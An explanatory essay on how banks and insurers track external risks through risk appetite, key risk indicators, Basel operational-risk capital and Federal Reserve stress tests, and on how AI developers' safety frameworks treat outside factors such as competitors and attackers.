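# How banks and insurers track external risks, and what AI developers can take from it

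## Risk appetite, risk indicators and factors a firm cannot control

Banks, insurers and similar firms use financial risk management to estimate the losses they might suffer and keep those losses within what they can bear. Some losses start inside the firm, with a careless loan or a dishonest trader, but many start outside it, for example when unemployment rises and borrowers stop paying, a government defaults on its bonds, or criminals find a new way to steal card details. Firms cannot control these events, but regulators expect them to prepare. The industry's common approach is to state an appetite for risk, set numerical limits, track indicators with thresholds, and specify who must act when an indicator crosses a threshold.

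Companies that develop advanced AI models also depend on things they do not control. A competitor may release an open-weight model (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), hostile users may change their methods, and legislatures may change the law. Several large developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Some researchers have proposed adding indicators of outside conditions to these frameworks. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five of the frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the companies often do not state what they mean by risk or why they set a threshold where they did. Banks and their supervisors had to settle similar questions of definition after the 2008 financial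 crisis.

### From the board's appetite to a breached limit

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. The board had noted in 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework that anyone could measure or act on, and a review in early 2013 found that firms and supervisors used different definitions.

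Its definitions build on one another. *Risk capacity* is the most risk a firm could take on with its present resources without breaking a hard constraint, such as the minimum capital that regulators require or its obligations to depositors. *Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk the firm decides in advance to take, which must lie within its capacity. *Risk limits* divide that appetite into numbers for each business line, legal entity, type of risk and concentration (such as the share of lending that goes to one industry). The *risk profile* is the risk the firm currently carries. The firm controls its risk by repeatedly comparing its profile with its limits and appetite.

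Many firms also speak of *risk tolerance*, a term the Financial Stability Board avoids because authors use it inconsistently. A tolerance is most useful when it limits both the probability and the severity of a loss, such as no more than a one-in-twenty chance of losing over £80 million in a year.

The board of directors approves the written risk appetite statement. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer (the executive who runs the firm's risk function) draft it and translate it into limits. The heads of the business lines work within those limits and report any breach to the chief risk officer. The chief risk officer also monitors the limits independently and must promptly tell the board and the chief executive about a material breach that could push the firm past its appetite. The chief executive keeps a policy on when to notify the supervisor, and internal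 auditors check whether people found and reported the breaches. Because this process could exist only on paper, the Financial Stability Board advised supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors had merely "rubber stamped" management's proposals.

After a breach, the principles require timely action but let the firm choose what to do. A business line that needs a higher limit can have one if the firm as a whole stays within its appetite. The firm can arrange this by increasing its capacity, cutting risk in another business line, or transferring an unused part of another line's limit. Raising the appetite itself requires approval from the board, which should discuss the change with its supervisor. A limit can therefore still move, but only after a named person has decided to move it and has taken responsibility for the decision.

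The principles also deal briefly with external conditions. They cover activities outside the firm's direct control, but their examples are subsidiaries and outsourcing suppliers rather than the state of the economy. The appetite statement has to hold in bad economic conditions as well as normal ones, and the firm should run stress tests (estimates of its losses under hypothetical bad conditions) to learn which events could take it past its appetite. Measurable limits matter because market conditions can push a firm over its capacity without its knowing. For example, a bank that makes no new loans can still breach its limits because its existing borrowers have become riskier.

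### Indicators and thresholds

Firms use indicators to notice when this has happened. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body for risk managers, defines a *key risk indicator* (KRI) as a metric that gives information on the level of exposure to a risk at a particular time. The metric needs an explicit link to that risk. Customer complaints are a reasonable KRI for processing errors, because an underlying problem is more likely when complaints rise. An indicator is "key" when it tracks an especially important risk, or tracks a risk especially well.

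A *key control indicator* (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works. One of the Institute's examples is the number of staff access rights to the network that are overdue for review. Whether a measure is a KRI or a KCI depends more on who uses it than on the measure itself. When a bank's dealers make a trade, a separate team confirms the details with the other party, and a third team settles the payment. The number of unconfirmed trades is a KCI for the confirmation team because it shows the control failing. The same number is a KRI for the settlement team because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail at settlement.

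Indicators also differ in timing. A *leading* indicator changes before losses occur, and a *lagging* one records what has already happened. Unemployment is a leading indicator of credit card losses because people who lose their jobs usually miss payments for some months before the lender writes off the debt. The write-offs are a lagging indicator. Unemployment is also an *external indicator*, meaning that it measures something outside the firm. So is the number of phishing attacks, which the Institute of Operational Risk lists among its ordinary examples.

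Firms set thresholds on an indicator so that its level determines what people must do, and by convention they colour the bands between the thresholds. Green requires only continued reporting. Amber requires a manager to investigate and usually to take some first measures, while red requires senior people to make a decision. A threshold that creates a duty to act is a *trigger*, and the colours serve little purpose without such duties. The Institute also warns that indicators may give an incomplete picture of a risk and cannot replace a proper assessment.

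### Cause and exposure

A firm's possible loss from an outside event depends on two quantities of very different kinds. Credit risk managers write the expected loss on a group of loans as a product:

expected loss = exposure × default rate × share of the debt lost on each default

Exposure is what borrowers owe, and the lender controls it, within the limits of its contracts, by deciding how much to lend and to whom. The default rate depends partly on which customers the lender selects and partly on conditions it can only observe, especially unemployment. Because expected loss is calculated by multiplying exposure by the default rate, a rise in defaults that the lender cannot prevent does less damage when exposure is smaller. The lender can also hold a larger capital buffer to absorb losses, which does not reduce the expected loss but can help the firm survive it.

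In an invented example, customers owe a card lender £1,000 million. When unemployment is 4.5%, 4% of balances default each year and the lender loses 80% of each defaulted balance, so the expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.8 = £32 million. The lender estimates from its own records that each further percentage point of unemployment adds 0.8 percentage points to the default rate. The board has set its appetite for card losses at £50 million a year.

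Expected losses would reach £50 million at a default rate of 6.25%, which corresponds to unemployment of about 7.3%. A red threshold at 7.3% would come too late to be useful, because shrinking a card portfolio takes most of a year. Management therefore sets both thresholds lower.

| Band | Unemployment | Expected annual loss on £1,000m | Action the threshold forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 5.5% | Below £38.4m | The card business reports the figure each month |
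| Amber | 5.5% to just under 6.5% | £38.4m to £44.8m | Within two weeks the chief risk officer stops automatic increases in credit limits, raises the credit score that new customers need, and informs the board |
| Red | 6.5% and above | £44.8m and above | The chief executive suspends new accounts and cuts unused credit limits at once; within 30 days the board approves a plan to bring balances down to £850m and add £20m of capital |

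Suppose unemployment passes 6.5% and reaches 7.5%, where the default rate is 6.4%. On the original balances, the lender would expect to lose £51.2 million, which is more than the board's appetite. On balances of £850 million, it expects to lose £43.5 million. The unemployment rate at which the lender would exceed its appetite has risen from about 7.3% to about 8.7%, although the lender did nothing that affected unemployment.

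The example simplifies real lending. The figure of 0.8 comes from past data, and the next recession may differ from the last. Customers in trouble also tend to draw on unused credit before they default, so exposure can grow just when the lender wants it to shrink. This gives the lender a reason to act on unused limits early. If the amber threshold is too low, though, the lender turns away good customers in years when no recession comes. The lender also needs a KCI alongside its KRI, to check that staff carry out the amber action. If they approve every tenth applicant despite a failed credit score, the action has not really been carried out, even if the dashboard shows that it has.

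Lenders can raise the unemployment rate if they all cut credit at the same moment, because households and firms then spend less and more people lose their jobs. A single lender cannot change the rate, so it can reasonably separate the cause of the risk from its own exposure to it. That separation is less sound for the banking system as a whole.

### The Basel II environment factors

In the card example, an indicator changes what managers do. Basel II, the international capital accord that banks began to apply in 2007, went further for operational risk by asking banks to let such factors influence how much capital they held. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from external events such as fraud and natural disasters.

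The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the forum in which national supervisors agree minimum standards for banks. Under its *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (AMA), a bank could calculate its operational risk capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. The bank could choose the type of model, but it had to meet a standard of soundness comparable to a 99.9% confidence level over one year, meaning enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand. The model had to draw on the bank's own loss records, loss data from outside the bank, expert scenarios, and "business environment and internal control factors". The Committee included these factors because loss records describe the past, and it wanted estimates that would respond sooner when a bank's situation improved or got worse. A bank had to justify each factor as a meaningful driver of risk, express it in numbers where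 possible, explain how strongly it moved the estimate, submit it to independent review and, over time, compare the results with actual losses.

In practice, banks considered the outside world less than the name suggests. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, published a survey of 42 AMA banks titled *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*. Its examples of the business environment are the bank's rate of growth, its staff turnover and its new products, which are all facts about the bank. Banks accounted for outside conditions mostly through the external loss data and the scenarios. The rules did not stop a bank from choosing an external factor, such as the volume of attacks on payment systems, but the bank would have had to justify the choice itself.

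Banks found even internal factors hard to use in calculating capital. By 2008 all 42 banks in the BIS survey applied such factors in managing risk, and 81% used KRIs or similar performance indicators. Only six banks (14%) used the factors to change their total capital directly, three inside the model and three as an adjustment afterwards. Another 69% used them indirectly, for example as material for scenarios. Part of the difficulty was that converting a measure such as staff turnover into a loss in euros takes judgement that is difficult to check. The indicators were also hard to validate because, as the survey acknowledged in a footnote, a good control prevents the losses against which a bank would have tested them.

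In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the AMA. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explains that the AMA was inherently complex, that banks modelled the same kind of risk too differently for their results to be compared, and that confidence in capital ratios had suffered. The Committee objected to internal models as a whole and did not single out the environment factors, but these were dropped along with the models. The final standard dates from December 2017 and took effect in the Basel text in January 2023.

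The formula in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* multiplies two numbers. The first, the business indicator component, comes from the bank's income and balance sheet: 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of business volume, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. The second is a multiplier based on past losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

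Here BIC is the business indicator component, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. A bank with a business volume of €2 billion has a BIC of €270 million. If it has lost an average of €18 million a year, its LC is also €270 million, the multiplier is 1, and its requirement is €270 million. If business volume stayed the same, one year with losses of €198 million would double the ten-year average, raising the multiplier to about 1.24 and the requirement to roughly €335 million.

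No term in this formula measures the bank's environment. A new method of fraud could spread through every neighbouring bank, and this bank's requirement would not change until it recorded losses of its own. Even then, the losses would not count in some countries, because supervisors may fix the multiplier at 1 for all banks. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an industry association for operational risk, lists Australia as a country that leaves loss history out and Canada as one that includes it. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) criticised the proposal as unstable and insensitive to risk. The Committee had accepted some loss of sensitivity in exchange for a number that outsiders could compare between banks. Banks can still use KRIs to decide what to do, but the results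 no longer enter the formula for their minimum operational risk capital.

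## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about external factors

Safety frameworks already contain rough equivalents of the indicators banks use. When a developer tests whether a model can help someone break into a network, the result serves as a key risk indicator (KRI). The share of harmful requests that get past the model's safeguards serves as a key control indicator (KCI). Both numbers describe the developer's own product. The frameworks mention conditions outside the company less often, and those conditions can give a developer reasons to act in opposite directions.

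If criminals become more numerous or better equipped, the same model can do more harm, so its developer has a reason to tighten its safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, the world also becomes more dangerous, but a careful developer's restraint prevents less harm, because criminals it refuses can use the competitor's model. Some developers have reserved the right to loosen their requirements in that case.

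### A rule that links tolerance, capability and safeguards

The fullest attempt to bring bank-style indicators into AI development is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Most of its authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. Campos and colleagues ask developers to start with a risk tolerance, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer a regulator to set the figure, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Where no regulator does, they want developers to set and publish their own. A developer that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what that level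 is.

The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of KRI and KCI thresholds. If a KRI reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues illustrate the rule with Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, as the KRI.

Invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a very costly cyberattack that depends on the developer's model. Twenty criminal groups a year try to use the model for such an attack. At the KRI threshold, which is a certain score on the benchmark, a group with unrestricted use of the model would succeed 2% of the time. For small values, the yearly probability of an attack is roughly:

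number of groups × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success

With 20 groups and a 2% chance of success, the result stays within 1% only if no more than 2.5% of the groups get past the safeguards, which is the KCI threshold. A developer that could not meet this threshold would have to keep the model's capability lower. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because developers have few safeguards that work against the most serious risks.

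If the number of groups then doubles to 40 and better software for running the model raises their chance of success to 4%, the safeguards must now stop all but about 0.6% of groups, even though the model has not changed. Testers who ran the benchmark only once, before release, would miss both changes. Campos and colleagues therefore also ask developers to monitor external KRIs, such as criminal use of language models and improvements in the tools that people combine with them. In their scheme, safeguards become stricter when these indicators worsen.

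The calculation depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds, for instance on which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. If two experts' estimates of the chance of success differ by a factor of ten, so do the resulting KCI thresholds. A bank can check its estimate of card defaults against millions of accounts, but an AI developer has few or no past catastrophes to compare with its forecast.

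### How the published frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, turned these ideas into a test and applied it to the frameworks of twelve companies. The test has 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

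Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall with existing methods. The rule described above starts from a defined risk tolerance, but every company scored below 25% on defining one.

The scores for external factors were lower still. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring how risk changes outside the company, while Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. No company scored above 10% on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. Most focused on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and had no process for noticing threats outside them.

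These figures are based on companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not match their practice. A company may monitor criminal use of its models closely but write little about it. Stelling and colleagues also note that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scoring criteria come from the same organisation as the scores, since Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers. Readers who doubt that methods from aviation and nuclear power suit AI will put less weight on a low percentage. The finding that most frameworks contain almost nothing on external monitoring depends less on the choice of criteria.

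Two of the best-known frameworks have also changed or are changing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% describes a version no longer in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Among the reasons its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, gave was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to rate its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

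California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A clause that lets a company relax a requirement when competitors behave badly may therefore affect its legal position as well as its own decisions.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

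Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of others from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

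Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to plan for.

One of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry does become stricter as outside attackers grow stronger. When a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends basing security on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Its own plan for such models depends less on attackers' strength. The company promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to simpler weapons, extended to more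 kinds of use.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must estimate the *absolute risk* from its models, meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the *marginal risk* (the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available tools) is small. It may still go ahead partly because the marginal risk is small. If it does so when the absolute risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation.

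If the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. This resembles the Financial Stability Board's rule that only a bank's board may raise its risk appetite.

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to particular actions in three situations:

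- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It delays development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall level of protection and delays until it can.
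- **One competitor has found a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt an equally good measure at similar or lower cost, it makes a significant effort to do so, but does not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in the most dangerous external situation, when several developers have highly capable models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but it is not obliged to.

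Anthropic's duty to delay also depends on clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and the company concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether a scenario applies. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so this uncertainty will be common, and the duty does not apply when Anthropic is uncertain. A bank's amber threshold, by contrast, requires managers to investigate before they are sure that anything is wrong.

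The appendix came closer to use in November 2026. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" when it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed. Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,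 2026).

A company that expects to have such a model soon may fall under the "in the lead" scenario, but only if no competitor is close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that only a few months often separate the leading US companies and that Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months. On those figures, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon catch up, so the commitment to delay would probably not apply.

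Anthropic nevertheless postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei described six weeks as substantial and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is some evidence that a company can act beyond its written duties, but outsiders still can't tell what Anthropic would do next time, when a delay might hurt its competitive position more.

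Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticises Anthropic's rewritten policy for dropping the promise to slow or stop alone when the company cannot show that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his criticism and summarises Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices the company has made, including delaying a model and supporting export controls. Those examples support Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, but they do not answer Calvin's narrower point. Under the earlier policy, outsiders could predict a pause from the state of Anthropic's own models, whereas now they would also need to know the state of its competitors.

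### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI published it, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, establish that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

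Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because it lets outsiders see the change and argue about it. The condition on overall risk protects less than it seems to. The more dangerous the competitor's system is, the less a second weakly protected system adds to the total risk, and the more easily OpenAI could conclude that loosening its safeguards would not add meaningfully to it. The promise to remain more protective is also weak if it only means more protective than the competitor whose poor safeguards prompted the change.

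An open-weight model could fit OpenAI's description of a system released without comparable safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its restrictions, and the original developer cannot monitor how people use it. Open-weight models tend to reach a given capability some time after closed ones, so a developer that waited long enough could find the condition met in one area after another.

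Google DeepMind and Meta also referred to other developers in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopted them, and it warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta set its thresholds by asking whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario, so an unchanged model can become less concerning under this test if equally capable tools appear elsewhere.

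The table sets out which way each clause points when conditions outside the developer change.

| Proposal or clause | Change outside the developer | Effect on its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues: external KRIs | Criminals use models more, or have better tools | Tighter |
| Anthropic: recommended security for the industry | Attackers outside any safety regime grow stronger | Tighter, but only as a recommendation |
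| Anthropic: in the lead | A competitor catches up | Looser: the duty to delay ends |
| Anthropic: careful competitors | One of them becomes careless | Looser: the duty to match and delay lapses |
| Anthropic: better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor improves its protection | Tighter, without a duty to delay |
| Anthropic: marginal risk in Risk Reports | Other developers' models impose high risk | May justify going ahead, with disclosure and higher approval |
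| OpenAI: adjusting requirements | A competitor releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | May loosen, under four conditions |

Under these frameworks, growing threats from attackers call for tighter safeguards, while careless competitors release a developer from a duty or allow it to relax one. This distinction is defensible in principle, but one event can have both effects. A powerful open-weight model gives criminals an alternative to closed models and a free component that they can combine with a closed model to do what neither model could do alone. A framework that contains only a competitor clause covers the first effect but not the second.

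### Static and dynamic baselines

Marginal risk depends on what a developer compares its model with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large developers, distinguishes a *static baseline*, the set of tools available at a fixed date, from a *dynamic baseline*, the set available now.

Anthropic uses both static and dynamic baselines. In its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. One baseline it gives as an example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is static, so a model does not stop counting as dangerous because a competitor has released a similar one. When Anthropic uses marginal risk to argue that it should go ahead, it uses a dynamic baseline, comparing its models with the other AI systems that exist at the time.

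Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. In a hypothetical example, five developers release models one after another, each 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. Each developer can report an increase of only 10% against a dynamic baseline, but the fifth model is 61% more dangerous than a static baseline set before the first release. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk as well would reveal such a rise if its estimates were sound, but would not prevent it.

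A static baseline has drawbacks too. If criminals can download an equally capable model, strict filters on a closed one may do little except turn away biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions. That depends on whether criminals would switch, and some would give up instead, because running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill. A developer that wants to rely on a dynamic baseline therefore needs evidence that the alternative is as capable and as easy to use as its own product. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the landscape has changed would require evidence of this kind, but OpenAI does not say what it would measure or what level would be enough.

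Whether a developer would restore safeguards it had relaxed may depend on why it relaxed them. Bank supervisors who release a capital buffer in a downturn expect banks to rebuild it in better years. Similarly, a developer that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's closed model could tighten them again once the competitor improved its safeguards. If the cause is an open-weight model, the reason for relaxing them may never go away, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

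## Macroeconomic scenarios in bank stress tests

The card lender in the earlier example cut its lending when unemployment rose. A large bank cannot rely on reacting in time, because a deep recession damages several kinds of lending at once and the bank may be unable to raise new capital in a crisis. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore estimates each year how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and normally uses the result to set part of each bank's capital requirement. Congress required the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis.

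### The 2026 scenarios

Banks with at least $100 billion in assets take the test, though the smaller of these generally take it only every other year. The Federal Reserve writes two scenarios for the economy. The baseline scenario stays close to the average projection of private forecasters. The severely adverse scenario describes a deep recession, and the Federal Reserve emphasizes that it is not a forecast.

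The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarterly values for 28 variables from the start of 2026 to early 2029. Sixteen describe the United States: six measures of activity and prices, including unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP); four measures of asset prices and market volatility; and six interest rates. The other twelve are economic growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate for the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia.

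In the severely adverse scenario, investors suddenly become unwilling to hold risky assets, and share prices fall by 58% within three quarters. Households and firms then spend less, and unemployment rises from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to 10% in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, both reaching their lowest point at the end of 2027. In the baseline scenario, unemployment rises to 4.6%, then gradually falls to 4.2%.

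Eight banks with large trading operations must also absorb the global market shock, a sudden change in a long list of market prices. Those eight and two others that hold or process securities on a large scale must also assume that their largest trading partner defaults without warning.

The severity of the scenario changes from year to year, and in 2026 the variables did not all move the same way. The Federal Reserve (2026) set the two years side by side when it published the results:

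| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| GDP, peak to trough | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds over US government bonds | Up 3.9 points to 5.0 points | Up 4.7 points to 5.7 points |
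| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

The 2026 scenario is harsher for a bank that lends to companies or property developers and slightly milder for a mortgage lender. (BBB is the lowest credit rating that investors consider safe enough to be "investment grade".) GDP falls much less, partly because of a new model for deriving the GDP path from the unemployment path. Unemployment reaches the same peak, so the smaller fall in GDP does not mean that the Federal Reserve imagined a gentler recession.

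### How the Federal Reserve chooses the severity

The Federal Reserve has for years published rules of thumb, which it calls guides, for two of the variables, unemployment and house prices. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to revise the test, explains the reasoning behind the guides.

Under the unemployment guide, the rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that does not bring it to 10%, which is roughly where it has peaked in severe recessions, the Federal Reserve raises it to 10% in most cases. The size of the shock therefore depends on where the economy starts:

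| Unemployment at the start | Peak under the guide | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% (the 2026 test) | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 6% | 10% to 11% | 4 to 5 points |
| 8% | 11% to 13% | 3 to 5 points |

The path to the peak is steep at first and then flattens. If *x₀* is the starting rate, *x* the peak, and *T* the number of quarters it takes to get there, the proposed formula for quarter *t* is:

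unemployment = x₀ + 2(x − x₀)(t/T) − (x − x₀)(t/T)²

With the 2026 figures, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% over seven quarters, reaching about 6% after one quarter and 9% after a year. This leaves banks little time to cut their lending before the losses start.

House prices need a different rule because they tend to rise over the decades, so a fixed price level would soon be out of date. The guide uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. In most circumstances the ratio falls by 25%, or to the low it reached in early 2012 after the housing crash, whichever is the larger fall. This makes the fall larger when house prices are especially high relative to income. For example, if the 2012 low is 100 and the ratio now stands at 140, it falls by 29% to return to the low. If the ratio stands at 120, returning to the low would be a fall of only 17%, so the 25% minimum applies.

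Both guides respond to *procyclicality*, the tendency of the financial system to exaggerate booms and slumps. Banks take more risk in good years, when they earn well and expect low losses, and in bad years they may refuse to lend even to sound borrowers, which deepens the slump. A stress test could make this worse. If the scenario always added 4 points to unemployment, it would be mildest after a long boom, when risks have built up unnoticed, and harshest in the middle of a recession. If it always used a level of 10%, it would hardly test banks once unemployment had reached 9%. The guide combines a minimum rise with a minimum level to avoid both results.

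The scenarios counter the economic cycle to some degree, becoming harsher as asset prices climb. Share prices fell by 58% in the 2026 scenario partly because they had risen by 16% during 2025. The Federal Reserve called the design "countercyclical" when it published the 2026 results. Its 2025 proposal more cautiously described a middle path that neither magnifies the cycle nor deliberately offsets it, because the purpose of the test is to make sure banks have enough capital. To counter booms directly, supervisors have a separate capital buffer, which they can raise when credit grows unusually fast.

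The Federal Reserve proposes its scenario in the autumn and finalises it in February. Economic conditions can change in between, but the Fed generally keeps the peak or low point of each variable as proposed, so that a worsening economy does not lead to a harsher test.

A scenario can also be too mild to be credible. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the largest banks against unemployment of 8.9%, which was worse than in most post-war recessions. The actual rate was 8.5% by March and reached 10% in October. The test was meant to show how much capital each bank had to raise, so a scenario that turned out too mild could have left some banks short of capital. The Federal Reserve now allows scenario variables to go beyond the historical record when conditions are already extreme.

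Banks usually complain that the scenarios are too severe. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) covers five responses to the proposed 2026 scenarios, including one in which the commenter called the severely adverse path overly severe and implausible. The final path was roughly as severe as the proposed one.

### From unemployment to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve applies the scenario to data on each bank's loans, securities and income as of the end of the previous year. It uses its own models, so a bank cannot lower its requirement by choosing optimistic ones. The models estimate how much the bank would lose on each kind of loan and how much it would earn over the same period. The loss estimate is the expected-loss calculation from the card example on a larger scale.

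The result is a path for the bank's *common equity tier 1* (CET1) ratio. CET1 capital is, broadly, the money that shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses first. The ratio divides this capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The value that matters is the lowest ratio over nine quarters. The scenario lasts thirteen quarters because banks must set money aside for future losses, so losses in the last four quarters affect the accounts in the ninth.

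Take an invented bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12%. The table gives its losses up to the lowest point:

| Loans | Amount | Variables that matter most | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $30bn | Unemployment | 18% | $5.4bn |
| Commercial property | $40bn | Commercial property prices | 8% | $3.2bn |
| Business loans | $60bn | GDP, corporate bond yields | 7% | $4.2bn |
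| Mortgages | $50bn | House prices, unemployment | 2% | $1.0bn |
| Total | $180bn | | | $13.8bn |

Over the same period, the bank earns $9 billion from interest and fees after costs. Ignoring tax, its net loss is $4.8 billion, which reduces its capital to $19.2 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its capital ratio falls to 9.6%.

The Federal Reserve converts this fall into the *stress capital buffer*, an amount of capital that the bank must hold above the legal minimum. The rule, which dates from 2020, is:

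buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

with a floor of 2.5%. If the invented bank plans to pay its shareholders $1.2 billion over four quarters, its buffer is 12.0 − 9.6 + 0.6 = 3.0%.

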